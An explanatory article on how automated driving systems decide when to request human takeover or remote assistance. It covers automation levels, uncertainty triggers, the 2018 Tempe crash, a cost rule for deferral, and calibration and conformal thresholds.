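# How automated driving systems decide when to hand over to a human

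## Levels of automation, fallback and the people who can be asked

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together can perform the whole task of driving for a sustained period without a person supervising it. Robotaxis use one, as do a small number of private cars that let the driver look away from the road in certain motorway traffic. Every ADS in service works only within limits, and Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, report agreement among researchers and practitioners that current systems cannot realistically handle everything a human driver can. At those limits, a person in the car may take the wheel, a person in a distant control centre may help, or the vehicle may stop by itself. Handover is the passage of control or judgement from the system to a person, and it depends on the system's estimate,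 which it must make in advance, of whether it can cope with what is coming.

Most of the field takes its vocabulary from J3016, a classification by the engineering society SAE International. ISO, the international standards body, publishes a technically equivalent edition, available as iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*. The classification has six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). For handover, the levels are most useful for identifying who must act when the system cannot, though they are easy to misread as a ranking of how capable a car is. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, studied how users, manufacturers and policymakers use the levels. They found a gap between the terms and what their audience understands by them, but also concluded that a clearly better scheme is hard to propose.

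### The driving task and its limits

The dynamic driving task is J3016's term for what a driver does from moment to moment: steering, accelerating and braking, watching the surroundings and responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others with lights, horn or gestures. It does not include choosing the destination. Engineers divide the task into operational and tactical functions. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which amends the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, classes small corrections of steering and speed and immediate reactions to avoid a crash as operational. It classes decisions about whether to overtake, when to begin and how fast to go as tactical. A car can perform operational functions such as lane keeping very well and still lack a sound basis for tactical decisions such as whether to enter a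 junction.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions the maker designed the system for, including road type, speed, weather, time of day and geographic area. One ADS may work only in dense motorway traffic, another only inside a fixed boundary around a city centre.

Under J3016, a fallback is needed when the vehicle leaves its ODD, or when a failure in the vehicle or the ADS means the system can no longer drive reliably. Either a person resumes driving, or a person or the ADS brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. (The UN's 2026 rules on ADS use the term "mitigated risk condition".) A system may drive without fault inside its ODD but have no dependable way to reach a minimal risk condition on its own, which is the ability that separates Level 4 from Level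 3.

### Who must act

At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed together, but the driver watches the road throughout and takes over whenever necessary, whether or not the system gives a warning. Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, a law firm's table of roles, also leaves the driver to judge whether the system should be on. A Level 2 system is not an ADS. Under the UN rules for such systems, in the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the assistance never replaces the driver, who always remains responsible for control. A driver who stops watching is still the driver and keeps that responsibility, because J3016 describes the role that the design gives a person.

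At Level 3 the ADS performs the whole driving task, and the person in the driver's seat may stop watching but must respond when the ADS issues a takeover request. This person is called the fallback-ready user. In one example from the text at iTeh Standards, a system built for motorway traffic jams reaches a crash scene it cannot get past, and the user takes over and steers around it. In another, a radar sensor fails, and the ADS keeps driving at reduced speed for several seconds while the user gets ready. How many seconds people need is a separate research subject. Some events, such as a tyre burst that anyone in the seat can feel, require the user to act without a request.

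If the user does not respond, a separate function may bring the vehicle to a controlled stop in its path. Some Level 3 systems can also pull over by themselves when the hard shoulder is clear. That does not make them Level 4, because they would still need the user on a road with no shoulder.

A Level 4 system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without human help. Depending on the fault and the location, it may stop in its lane, move to the roadside or return to its depot. The ADS may offer control to anyone in the driver's seat, but the manufacturer may rule this out where a takeover would increase the risk of a crash. Level 5 removes the limits of the ODD, and no such system exists.

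A level applies to the feature in use, not to the car. The same vehicle can park itself at Level 4 and then offer only Level 2 assistance on the road home. In June, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported the adoption of global rules that also classify features. Type ADSF-1 features need a fallback user, and type ADSF-2 features do not. In SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal to clarify the guidance on those rules, both types must aim to stop in a safe and lawful place after leaving the ODD.

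Level 3 users are becoming rarer. According to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), BMW is discontinuing its Level 3 system in this year's revision of the 7 Series, and the analysts expect Mercedes-Benz to drop its own from two models. The equipment cost buyers €6,000 to €7,000 and until recently worked only in good weather, at up to 60 km/h, on approved German motorways. Use of hands-free Level 2 systems, which leave the driver liable, is growing instead. If that continues, fewer private drivers will be formally asked to take over after a period of not watching the road, and more of the requests that matter will come from driverless fleets.

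### Help from a distance

A robotaxi may have nobody in the driver's seat, or a passenger who cannot drive, so help has to come over a wireless network. In 2021, SAE added terms for two kinds of remote help to J3016. In an interview about the revision (SAE, 2021), the interviewer described both kinds as "a bit over the horizon".

In the SAE definition that Shi and colleagues quote, remote assistance is information or advice that a distant person gives a driverless vehicle so it can continue its trip when the ADS meets a situation it cannot manage. In remote driving, a distant person performs some or all of the driving task in real time, including braking and steering.

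Shi and colleagues propose a test for whether a remote person is assisting or driving. They group the stages of driving software into sense, plan and act. If the vehicle uses the person's input while sensing or planning, the person is assisting and the ADS is still driving. If the input goes straight to the controllers or actuators, the person is driving. The equipment the person uses does not determine the answer. For example, if a car has stopped because its software classified a shadow as an obstacle, an operator with a steering wheel and pedals could continue straight ahead to show that the car may drive over it. This is assistance as long as the software takes from the input only that the road is clear, then plans and executes the movement itself.

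Where the input goes also determines whether the vehicle can reject it. Since 2021, German law has provided for a "technical supervisor" of Level 4 vehicles, whom Shi and colleagues class as a remote assistant. When the vehicle requests help, the supervisor may approve a manoeuvre that the vehicle has proposed or suggest another. The vehicle must check the suggestion and reject it if it might endanger someone. A remote driver has to watch the vehicle continuously, since watching is part of driving, but the supervisor does not. Germany has permitted remote driving on public roads since December 2025, under an ordinance that runs for five years.

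Shi and colleagues also describe a weakness in the vehicle's veto. If an assistant tells the ADS that an area is drivable although the ADS had detected an object there, the vehicle may disregard the object and move outside its ODD, where its collision avoidance is no longer reliable. They hold that the assistant must monitor the vehicle continuously in such cases. A human answer can therefore remove a safeguard as well as add one, so safety depends heavily on the assistant's skill. AVSC (2026), an industry consortium on automated vehicle safety, published a voluntary best practice in August on how to train, qualify and assess remote assistants.

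### Four choices at a dark junction

A car may approach a junction whose traffic lights are dark, as robotaxis did in San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025. Nothing in the car has failed. Whether it has left its operational design domain (ODD) depends on whether the maker included dark signals in it, and the software may not clearly recognise the case either way. Many handovers happen because of doubt, meaning that the system's own scores or checks indicate it may not be able to handle what is ahead, even though it has no fault and has not clearly left its ODD.

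With a Level 2 system the driver should already have noticed the lights and acted. An ADS has four choices.

The car can continue. Where local law treats a dark signal as an all-way stop, as California's does, it stops at the line, waits its turn and crosses. This is the least disruptive option, and it is the right one if the car has perceived the scene correctly, meaning that the lights are dark rather than hidden by glare or a lorry, other drivers are taking turns, and no police officer is directing traffic.

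The driving system can call a stronger system on board, such as a larger model that examines more of the camera images or reasons through the scene in writing before it outputs an action. (Engineers also call this a fallback, in a looser sense than J3016's.) This requires no person or network, but it takes time. At 50 km/h a car travels about 14 metres per second, so it covers about 40 metres during three seconds of extra computation unless it is already slowing down. A stronger model may also fail for the same reason as the weaker one. For example, if the officer is outside every camera's view, reasoning longer about the images will not reveal the officer.

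When the traffic lights at a junction are out, the automated driving system can hand the decision to a human, which researchers call deferral. At Level 3, it issues a takeover request early enough for the driver to look up and understand the junction before reaching it. A driverless car can send its images to a remote assistant, who confirms that the lights are out and authorises the car to drive itself across. Where the law and the network allow, a remote driver can drive it across instead. Deferral is even more attractive when an officer is directing traffic, since a person can usually read a hand signal that the software cannot.

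Alternatively, the car can stop and stay stopped. The traffic rule requires it to stop at the line anyway, but if it remains there, it becomes an obstacle at a junction that has already lost its signals. A minimal risk condition reduces risk without eliminating it, and the remaining risk depends a good deal on where the car stops.

The car can combine these choices in sequence. It might brake gently while the larger model runs, send a request if the result is still uncertain, and stop if no answer comes. Each step leaves less distance for the next.

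### Missed and needless requests

An ADS that must choose when to ask for help can make two kinds of error: a missed request, where it carries on alone although it needs help, and a needless request, where it asks for help with a situation it would have handled. A request that arrives too late for anyone to use counts as missed, even if the log records it.

At the dark junction, the software might detect no red light and drive straight through when it should have asked a human. Most missed requests will lead to nothing worse than a blocked crossing or another driver braking hard, but the worst outcome is a collision, which is rare but severe enough to outweigh the others in any sensible assessment of the risk.

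A needless request does less harm each time but can happen far more often. At Level 3, it interrupts a driver who was promised freedom from watching the road, and it forces a change of control that carries some risk of its own. Drivers who get many such requests may begin to answer them slowly or stop using the system. S&P Global lists regular deactivation among the reasons Level 3 disappointed its buyers. In a driverless fleet, a needless request takes up a remote assistant's time and holds up traffic behind the waiting car. It can also delay help for other cars in the fleet. If a power cut knocks out the traffic lights at fifty junctions, a car that didn't need help may be ahead of one that did in the queue for help.

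Stops can also be unnecessary, and at least one law allows for this. The European Commission's 2026 rules on automated valet parking cover a car that only appears to leave its ODD, for instance because of a brief error in its estimated position. Once the system confirms that the car is inside the boundary, it may continue the trip immediately, and the episode does not count as a reason for a minimal risk condition.

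A system that asked for human help at every junction would never miss a necessary request, but it would ask too often for anyone to want to ride in it. If a system asks whenever its measure of doubt passes a threshold, lowering that threshold leads to fewer missed requests but more needless ones. Reducing both requires a better measure of doubt.

Both errors are hard to count. When a person takes over, nobody sees what the ADS would have done, so a needless request looks much like a justified one. If a car crosses the dark junction without registering the signals and meets no one, its record shows an uneventful trip.

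## What triggers a request for help, and when asking is worth its cost

An ADS can estimate its uncertainty by checking whether it is still inside its ODD, whether its hardware works, whether its planned path breaks a rule, whether its models agree, whether the scene resembles its training data, and how much probability its networks assign to their outputs. Each check misses some problems, so developers combine them. They also have to decide how strong a signal must be before the car interrupts a person, weighing the harm of needless interruptions against the harm of failing to ask for help.

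### Boundaries, faults and broken rules

Leaving the ODD is the easiest trigger to build when the boundary is a line on a map. The software has the car's route, so it can request help well before the car reaches the boundary. Uber's test cars in Arizona worked this way in 2018, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) final report on a fatal crash involving one of them. Uber had mapped each route in advance, and the software continually compared sensor data with the map to confirm the car's position. Before the car left the mapped area, an alert told the operator in the driver's seat to take over. If the operator did nothing, a second alert sounded at the boundary and the car began to slow.

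Uber's system checked only part of its ODD this way. The company also ruled out driving in heavy rain and snow, but relied on the operator to notice the weather. A condition that no sensor measures cannot trigger a request. A boundary check also doesn't help at a place like the dark junction, where the car may still be inside its ODD.

Hardware self-diagnosis detects failures inside the vehicle, such as a camera that stops sending images. In Uber's cars, a sensor error or data-recording problem made the ADS disengage immediately, and the alert sounded at the same moment, so the operator got no advance notice. Such alerts are rarely needless, since something has broken. But hardware self-diagnosis does not detect when a network misreads the images from a working camera.

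A rule check tests the planned path before the car follows it. The software might reject any path that leaves the road, passes too close to another vehicle or needs harder braking than the design allows. These checks are fast and easy to audit, but they rely on the car's own model of its surroundings. If the software wrongly predicts that a pedestrian will stand still, a path that hits her a second later will pass the check.

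### Disagreement between models

An ensemble is a set of networks trained for the same task from different random starting points or on different samples of the data. Their predictions tend to match when the training data was enough to determine the answer and differ when it wasn't, so the spread can be used as a measure of doubt. If four networks predict that a cyclist will ride straight on and a fifth predicts a left turn, that disagreement is a reason for the car to slow down or ask for help. The method fails when all the networks share a gap in their training, because they can then make the same wrong prediction. Five networks also need roughly five times the computation of one.

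A system can also measure disagreement between two different kinds of model. Xu and Sankar (2026), in *Gating Before Commitment*, tested a gate that compares another vehicle's apparent intent with the geometry of the scene. A gate is a component that decides whether to call a fallback, usually by comparing a score with a threshold. A small language model reads a text record of positions, speeds and lanes, then labels the other vehicle's intent as yield, block, merge, pass or uncertain, with a confidence *c*. A geometric predictor separately classifies the motion, including any sideways move the automated car has planned. A fixed table then gives the disagreement *d* between the two, from 0 to 1.

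Every tenth of a second, the gate computes (1 − *c*) + *d* and updates a running average, weighting the new value 0.3 and the old average 0.7. When the average reaches 0.35, the gate blocks the sideways move and steers the plan back towards the lane centre. It does not call a human, although a takeover request could depend on the same score.

The main test was a replay of a real crash from video. A car met an oncoming pickup on a rural road, then swerved over the centre line, left the road and rolled. Xu and Sankar had no access to the car's planner, so they used a substitute that reproduced the error. Just after the pickup passed, the language model labelled its intent as "pass" with a confidence of only 0.51, while the car's planned path cut across the lane, a disagreement scored at 0.8 in the table. That single reading came to 1.29 and added about 0.39 to the average, enough to trip the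 gate. The gate fired 68 milliseconds after the drift began and 166 milliseconds before the car would have left its corridor. It kept the car in the corridor in all ten replays, but the decisions were the same each time, so the replays amount to one case. A simple check on the road corridor detected the excursion sooner, but in this experiment it only raised a flag and did not change the plan.

In three of four more crash clips, the gate fired 0.8 to 1.4 seconds before the drift. In the fourth, it fired 1.1 seconds after. It could not keep the car in its corridor in any of the four, because the car was already at the edge when the gate fired. Xu and Sankar had decided in advance that the gate should fire before the drift in all five cases. It did so in three, and they report the criterion as failed.

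False triggers matter just as much if such a score is used to call a person. The first version of the gate counted the label "uncertain" as half a conflict, and it fired nine times in 5.9 minutes of ordinary driving. The revised version treats "uncertain" as an abstention and fired twice, which is still about once every three minutes. Passengers might not notice a small path correction that often, but takeover requests at that rate would make a Level 3 car useless.

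Xu and Sankar also removed parts of the score to test how much each contributed. Without the confidence term, the gate missed two of the five failures. A geometric rule that looked only for a lane crossing, but could still be blocked by the model's "uncertain" label, caught all five, though later than the full score in four of them. The geometric rule did better in a larger test on 2,257 recorded tracks of other road users. With both methods set to a false-positive rate of 9.3%, it detected 80% of the conflicts and the full score detected 23%. The rule that defined a conflict in this test also produced the model's training labels and uses some of the same motion cues as the geometric rule, so the size of the gap may not hold in other tests. Five failures and one set of tracks are weak evidence for including the language model in the gate, but the case for checking a planned manoeuvre against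 a second reading of the scene is somewhat better.

### Unfamiliar scenes and low confidence

A detector of unfamiliar inputs estimates how much a new scene differs from the training data, for example by comparing a network's internal summary of the image with its summaries of the training images. It can pick out an overturned lorry or a horse on the motorway without identifying either. It will also flag harmless novelties, such as a bus in an odd colour. It can miss a scene that combines ordinary parts in an unusual way, such as a junction where the traffic lights are out, because it looks much like any other junction.

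The gate shows what can happen without such a detector. On eight minutes of motorway recordings from outside its calibration data, it fired 7.5 times a minute, about 22 times its earlier rate, though the comparison is rough because the two sets of recordings had different sampling rates. The lane estimator relied on a yellow centre line that these roads did not have, and it found the lane in only 4.5% of the frames. The gate could not distinguish a dangerous manoeuvre from a road where the lane estimator failed.

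The probability a network assigns to its own answer can signal doubt without extra computation, as when an object scores 55% pedestrian and 45% cyclist. But a network can assign 99% to a wrong answer, and its probabilities usually have to add up to 100% across the classes it was trained on, even when the object belongs to none of them. These probabilities are useful for decisions only if they are calibrated, meaning that events given a 10% probability happen about 10% of the time. Instead of using these probabilities, some researchers train probes to predict failure from a network's activations.

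A network's uncertainty can show up as low confidence at one instant, or as output that keeps changing even though confidence is fairly high at every instant.

### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first recorded death of a pedestrian in a collision with a self-driving car. The system was still in development, and Uber employed an operator to sit behind the wheel, watch the road and intervene. The NTSB's final report reconstructs how the software classified the woman in the last six seconds:

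| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, a laser sensor) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
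| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical annex to the investigation, explains why the predictions were so poor. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions, so the path predictor kept restarting from a single point even though the woman was walking steadily across the road. It treated anything labelled "other" as stationary. The design also didn't account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

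The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but held back braking for a full second without alerting the operator. Uber had added this pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had been looking down, with a television show streaming on her phone, and she took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

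None of the usual triggers was present. The car was on its mapped route and its sensors were working. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software even produced a path around the woman that briefly counted as valid. The best evidence of trouble was the disagreement between the system's successive classifications of her, which led to neither braking nor an alert.

An alert 1.2 seconds before impact would not have been enough either. By the NTSB's calculations, the car had to start braking hard about two seconds before impact to stop short of the woman. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice her and react. This operator was distracted, and she had taken three seconds to assume control when the system alerted her to a disengagement earlier in the trip. If she had needed three seconds again, the alert would have had to sound about five seconds before impact, when the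 software had been tracking the woman for barely half a second. In a case like this, it is better for an uncertain car to slow down by itself than to alert a distracted person.

Uber later removed the pause and kept an object's position history when its classification changed. The company reported that when it ran the crash data through newer software, braking began more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. It also told investigators that removing the pause had not led to more false alarms at its new test speeds of up to 25 mph. Both claims come from Uber, and low speeds are not a demanding test, but the results suggest that the pause had very little benefit.

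### What a request is worth

With its pause, Uber in effect weighed the harm of needless emergency manoeuvres against the harm of late ones. The same kind of judgement can be written down for requests for human help.

Suppose that the system's plan fails with probability *p*, that the human's decision fails with probability *h*, and that a failure costs *F* in either case. Asking costs *A*, whatever the outcome. This covers the person's time, the interruption, the delay and any risk in the change of control. If the car carries on alone, its expected cost is *p* × *F*. If it asks, the expected cost is *h* × *F* + *A*. Asking is the better choice when

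*pF* > *hF* + *A*

and dividing both sides by *F* gives

*p* > *h* + *A*/*F*.

Suppose a human fails twice in 10,000 such situations (*h* = 0.0002), a request costs 10 and a failure costs 100,000, in any currency. Then *A*/*F* is 0.0001 and the threshold is 0.0003. If the system's plan has a failure probability of 0.0005, carrying on costs 50 on average and asking costs 20 + 10 = 30, so the car should ask. If the probability is 0.00025, carrying on costs 25 and asking still costs 30, so the car should continue. The human is still slightly more reliable, but that saves only 5 on average, which is less than the 10 the request costs.

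The threshold is low because a failure does so much harm. Among situations exactly at the threshold, the system would have handled 9,997 out of 10,000 without help. Even where *p* is as high as 1%, 99 requests in 100 will be needless in hindsight. A car that follows the rule perfectly will therefore look overcautious to the people who answer its requests, and a low share of useful requests does not show that the threshold is wrong. A low share may still do harm if it leads people to ignore the requests, which raises *h*.

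A slow or ill-informed human has the same effect. Suppose a remote assistant answers in time in 99% of cases, with a failure probability of 0.0002, but answers too late in the other 1%, with a failure probability of 0.1. The overall *h* is then 0.99 × 0.0002 + 0.01 × 0.1, or about 0.0012, which is six times the original figure. Nearly all of the increase comes from the rare late answers. The threshold rises to 0.0013, so the plan with a failure probability of 0.0005 no longer justifies a request. Asking would now cost about 130 on average, compared with 50 for carrying on. Whenever *h* is greater than *p*, the car should not ask, even if asking itself has no cost.

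Since *h* grows as the time left to respond runs out, a car that waits for better evidence about *p* also leaves its human less able to help. In Tempe, 1.2 seconds before impact, the operator had almost no chance of preventing the collision, so asking for help was worthless by then, although braking was still worthwhile. The same calculation applies to the car's other options, such as stopping or calling a larger model, each of which has its own chance of failure and its own cost. The sensible choice is the option with the lowest expected cost.

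The rule needs accurate inputs, and *p* is the hardest to estimate. A threshold of 0.0003 means three failures in 10,000 comparable situations, so developers need tens of thousands of cases to check whether a score of that size is even roughly right. *F* also varies with the situation. If the worst likely outcome at a quiet junction is a blocked crossing, with *F* at 1,000, the threshold in the first example rises from 0.0003 to 0.0102. A car that used one threshold for every kind of doubt would ask too often about minor problems or too rarely about serious ones.

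### From the reject option to learning to defer

The rule comes from research on classifiers, programs that assign inputs to categories. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, trace it to Chow, who in 1970 studied the trade-off between a classifier's accuracy and how often it declines to answer. Declining, known as the reject option, carries a fixed penalty *c*, with the penalty for an error set at 1, and the classifier should answer only if it is at least 1 − *c* confident. Chow's rule is the rule above with a human who never fails, so *h* is zero and *c* equals *A*/*F*. With the figures from the first example, the system would have to be 99.99% confident to carry on alone.

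Selective prediction limits how often the system may decline a case, instead of setting a penalty for each request. This suits a fleet whose remote assistants can handle a limited number of requests an hour. Researchers judge such a system by its risk-coverage curve. Coverage is the share of cases the system handles itself, and risk is its error rate on those cases. Imagine 10,000 junctions at which a car acting alone would fail 20 times. At full coverage, the risk is 0.2%. Suppose the car hands over the 500 junctions with the highest doubt scores, and these include 15 of the 20 failures. Coverage falls to 95%, and risk falls to 5 in 9,500, or about 0.05%. Repeating this for every threshold on the doubt score gives the full curve. If the score were useless, the curve would stay flat at 0.2%, because the car would be handing over junctions at random.

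The risk-coverage curve is the same however well people handle the 500 junctions after the handover. If they fail at 1% of them, that adds 5 failures, and the total is 10, compared with 20 if the fleet had never asked for help. If they fail at 4%, perhaps because these junctions are hard for anyone, that adds 20 failures, and the total is 25, which is worse than never asking.

Learning to defer accounts for the human's errors. Madras and colleagues introduced the approach in *Predict Responsibly* (2017), and Mozannar and Sontag derived the optimal policy. They penalize the system for the classifier's mistakes when it answers and for the expert's mistakes when it defers. The system should then defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier's best answer, or whenever *p* is at least *h* in the notation used here. They note that a penalty for consulting the expert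 is easy to add, and this supplies the missing *A*/*F*. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) writes the penalty for deferring as α times the expert's error plus β. With α equal to 1 and β equal to *A*/*F*, this is the same rule.

Mozannar and Sontag show that training a classifier together with the component that decides when to defer to an expert can work better than training the classifier first, estimating the expert's reliability separately, and comparing the two. In their example, the data contain two groups, and the expert is perfect on the larger one. A simple classifier trained by itself fits both groups badly. With joint training, the classifier can be fitted mainly to the smaller group while the expert handles the larger one. Their method adds "defer" as another output of the network and trains everything at once. They tested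 it on photographs, offensive-language detection and chest X-rays, with simulated experts for some of the tasks. They did not test it on driving, where the expert's answer can arrive too late to use.

The method also needs examples of the expert's decisions, each matched with the correct answer. For driving, this means records of how people handled the situations that the car might hand over, including those in which it did not ask for help, and such records are scarce.

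A further limit would remain even with more data. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, prove that the deferring component makes the best choices only if its estimates are fine-grained enough to separate the cases where the human is better from those where the system is. The more expert the human, the more detail this can take, until the component models the human's judgement in such detail that the human may no longer be needed. The problem is worse when the human has information that the system lacks. The system can then use only the human's average reliability over everything it cannot observe, so it may carry on in a case where the human would have known better.

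If a police officer at the dark junction is outside every camera's view, the car's scores don't change, so the car may have no reason to ask for help. A person in the driver's seat could see the officer through the side window, but a remote assistant who sees only the car's camera images could not.

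## Calibrating the score that decides

A car that asks for help when its failure score passes a threshold chooses well only if the score is close to the true failure rate. At the quiet junction in the earlier example, asking is the better choice once the failure probability exceeds 1.02%. If the software scores a crossing at 0.5%, the car carries on. But if such crossings fail 3% of the time, the average loss is 30 from carrying on and about 10 from asking, so the car makes the wrong choice every time.

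Engineers can't check a single predicted probability, because one crossing either succeeds or fails. They have to group many predictions with similar scores and count how often the predicted event happened.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram shows how well a score is calibrated across its whole range. It groups predictions into bins by their stated probability and plots each bin as a point, with the average stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. If the score is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. When the score is a failure probability, a point above the diagonal means failures are more common than the software estimates.

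Expected calibration error (ECE), which *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) describes as perhaps the most widely used measure, condenses the diagram into one number:

ECE = Σᵢ (*n*ᵢ / *N*) × |*o*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ|

Here *N* is the number of predictions, *n*ᵢ the number in bin *i*, *s*ᵢ the average stated probability in that bin and *o*ᵢ the observed frequency. The formula gives the average gap between the points and the diagonal, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

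Suppose a car crosses 100,000 junctions without help, with these invented results:

| Stated failure probability | Crossings | Failures expected | Failures observed | Observed rate | Contribution to ECE (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 90,000 | 9 | 9 | 0.01% | 0 |
| 0.1% | 8,000 | 8 | 16 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| 0.5% | 1,800 | 9 | 54 | 3% | 0.045 |
| 10% | 200 | 20 | 60 | 30% | 0.040 |

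The ECE looks excellent at 0.093 percentage points because 90% of the crossings are in a bin with no gap. Yet the software predicted 46 failures and there were 139. The third row's error harms decisions most. With the threshold at 1.02%, the car carries on at all 1,800 of those crossings when it should ask for help, and 54 of them fail. The gap in the bottom row is larger, but the car asks for help there anyway, so the error doesn't change its decision. Calibration near the threshold is what matters for requests, and ECE gives that region very little weight.

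ECE can be zero for a useless score. If the software assigned every crossing a score equal to the overall failure rate of 0.139%, the stated and observed rates would match exactly, but the car would never request help.

A bin can also look right because two errors cancel out. Suppose 10 of 1,000 crossings with a score of 1% fail. If 9 of those failures are among the 100 crossings at night, the true failure rate is 9% at night and about 0.1% by day. Nalisnick and colleagues define calibration relative to a particular way of grouping cases because a score may be calibrated for all junctions together but badly wrong for junctions at night.

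Research in other fields suggests that calibration often gets worse, or becomes impossible to judge, where cases are rare. In *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), which tested language models on rare diseases, the largest model's expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.42 on the less rare diseases to 0.73 on the rarest. The solar-flare forecasts in *EVEREST* (2026) exceeded 80% in only eight test cases. All eight were flares, and the paper attributes the calibration error of 0.19 to the small sample. If the true chance of a flare were 80% in each case, all eight would still be flares about one time in six, so the sample is too small to show whether the forecasts were well calibrated. A developer with only a handful of high-risk crossings has the same problem.

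### Temperature scaling

The standard fix for miscalibrated probabilities is temperature scaling. A network that estimates the probability of failure produces a raw number *z*, called a logit, and converts it to a probability with 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*)). Temperature scaling replaces *z* with *z*/*T*, where *T* is a single number that developers fit on held-out data without retraining the network. A *T* above 1 moves probabilities towards 50%, and a *T* below 1 moves them towards 0 or 100%. For example, a logit of −4 gives a failure probability of 1.8% without scaling and 11.9% with *T* = 2.

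A single temperature *T* can't correct errors that differ across the range of scores. Raising the bottom row of the table from 10% to its observed 30% requires a *T* of about 2.6. The same *T* raises the top row from 0.01%, which was already correct, to 2.8%, and the car would then ask for help at all 100,000 crossings. Temperature scaling also keeps the scores in the same order, so the same crossings remain the most doubtful and the risk-coverage curve doesn't change.

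A temperature fitted in one setting may fail in another. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) fitted temperatures on one collection of chest X-rays and applied them to another. ECE improved only in some cases, and confidence in wrong answers rose systematically. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that a temperature fitted on clear satellite images did not help on cloudy ones, where the average calibration error of one group of models was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) describes a newer variant that sets a separate temperature for each input, based on how its confidence ranks among others. The paper argues that this is more stable when conditions change, as long as the ranking stays roughly the same. That condition fails in the most dangerous case, when the network is highly confident and wrong about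 an unfamiliar scene.

### A threshold from recorded failures

Conformal prediction is a way to set a threshold without relying on the score's stated value. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, used it to limit the share of dangerous situations in which a warning system stays silent. The same method works for requests for help. Developers need a set of situations in which the ADS failed, or would have failed without help, and must keep these out of the network's training data. Then they

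1. run the software on each of the *n* failures and record its doubt score;
2. sort the scores from lowest to highest;
3. choose the share of failures the system may miss, multiply it by *n* + 1, and round down to get a whole number *k*;
4. set the threshold at the *k*th lowest score, so that the car asks whenever its score is at least that high.

With 39 recorded failures and a limit of 5%, *k* is 0.05 × 40 = 2, and the threshold is the second-lowest score. If the next failure resembles the recorded ones, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 40 places when all the scores are ranked together. The car misses the failure only if its score is in one of the two lowest places, which has a probability of 2 in 40, or 5%.

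The method needs *k* to be at least 1, which takes 19 recorded failures for a 5% bound and 999 for a 0.1% bound. With fewer, the system can guarantee the bound only by requesting a takeover every time. With exactly 19, the threshold for the 5% bound is the lowest score among them, so one unusual failure could make a whole fleet request takeovers constantly. Luo and colleagues use a slightly more cautious bound that needs 20 and 1,000 failures instead, and they advise about 30 for a 5% limit to avoid too many false alarms.

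At the failure rate in the table, a fleet would need about 14,000 crossings to record 19 failures and about 720,000 to record 999. Better software takes longer to calibrate because it fails less often.

The bound holds even if the score is uninformative, but the car then requests a handover almost all the time. Luo and colleagues showed this on simulated robot grasps. With a real score and a 5% limit, the system missed 5% of the failed grasps and gave false alarms on 11% of the successful ones. When they replaced the score with random numbers, the bound still held, but the false-alarm rate rose to between 90% and 95%.

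They also tested the method on two sets of recorded drives, nuScenes and Lyft. The system had to warn when another road user was about to come too close. With only 50 to 70 dangerous examples, the share of dangerous situations it missed stayed within one or two percentage points of the chosen limit. On nuScenes, it gave false alarms in well under 1% of safe situations. This is good evidence that the method can work on driving data, though the distance to another car is easier to measure than whether a plan would have failed.

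*Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy, 2026) uses a similar threshold on a gate that decides whether to change a robot arm's instructions. In simulation, the uncalibrated gate changed the instructions in 38.9% of the cases where a change would do harm. With a 10% limit, this fell to 9.3%. Many robot failure detectors, including *SAFE* (2025), instead calibrate on successful runs, which limits false alarms but not missed failures.

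Another limitation is that the 5% is an average over all the calibration sets a developer might have collected, and a developer has only one. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, drew 1,000 calibration sets from a collection of photographs, with a target of 90% coverage. The standard method averaged 90.1%, but only 55% of the sets reached the target.

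The same arithmetic applies to missed failures. With 19 independent failures and a 5% limit, the probability that the true miss rate exceeds 5% is 0.95¹⁹, or about 38%. Reducing that probability to 10% takes 45 failures, or 2,302 if the limit is 0.1%. These minimums are more realistic for a company that is responsible for the one threshold it deploys.

### When the next failure is unlike the recorded ones

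The counting argument assumes that the recorded failures and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to come in any order. Ordinary driving violates this assumption in several ways.

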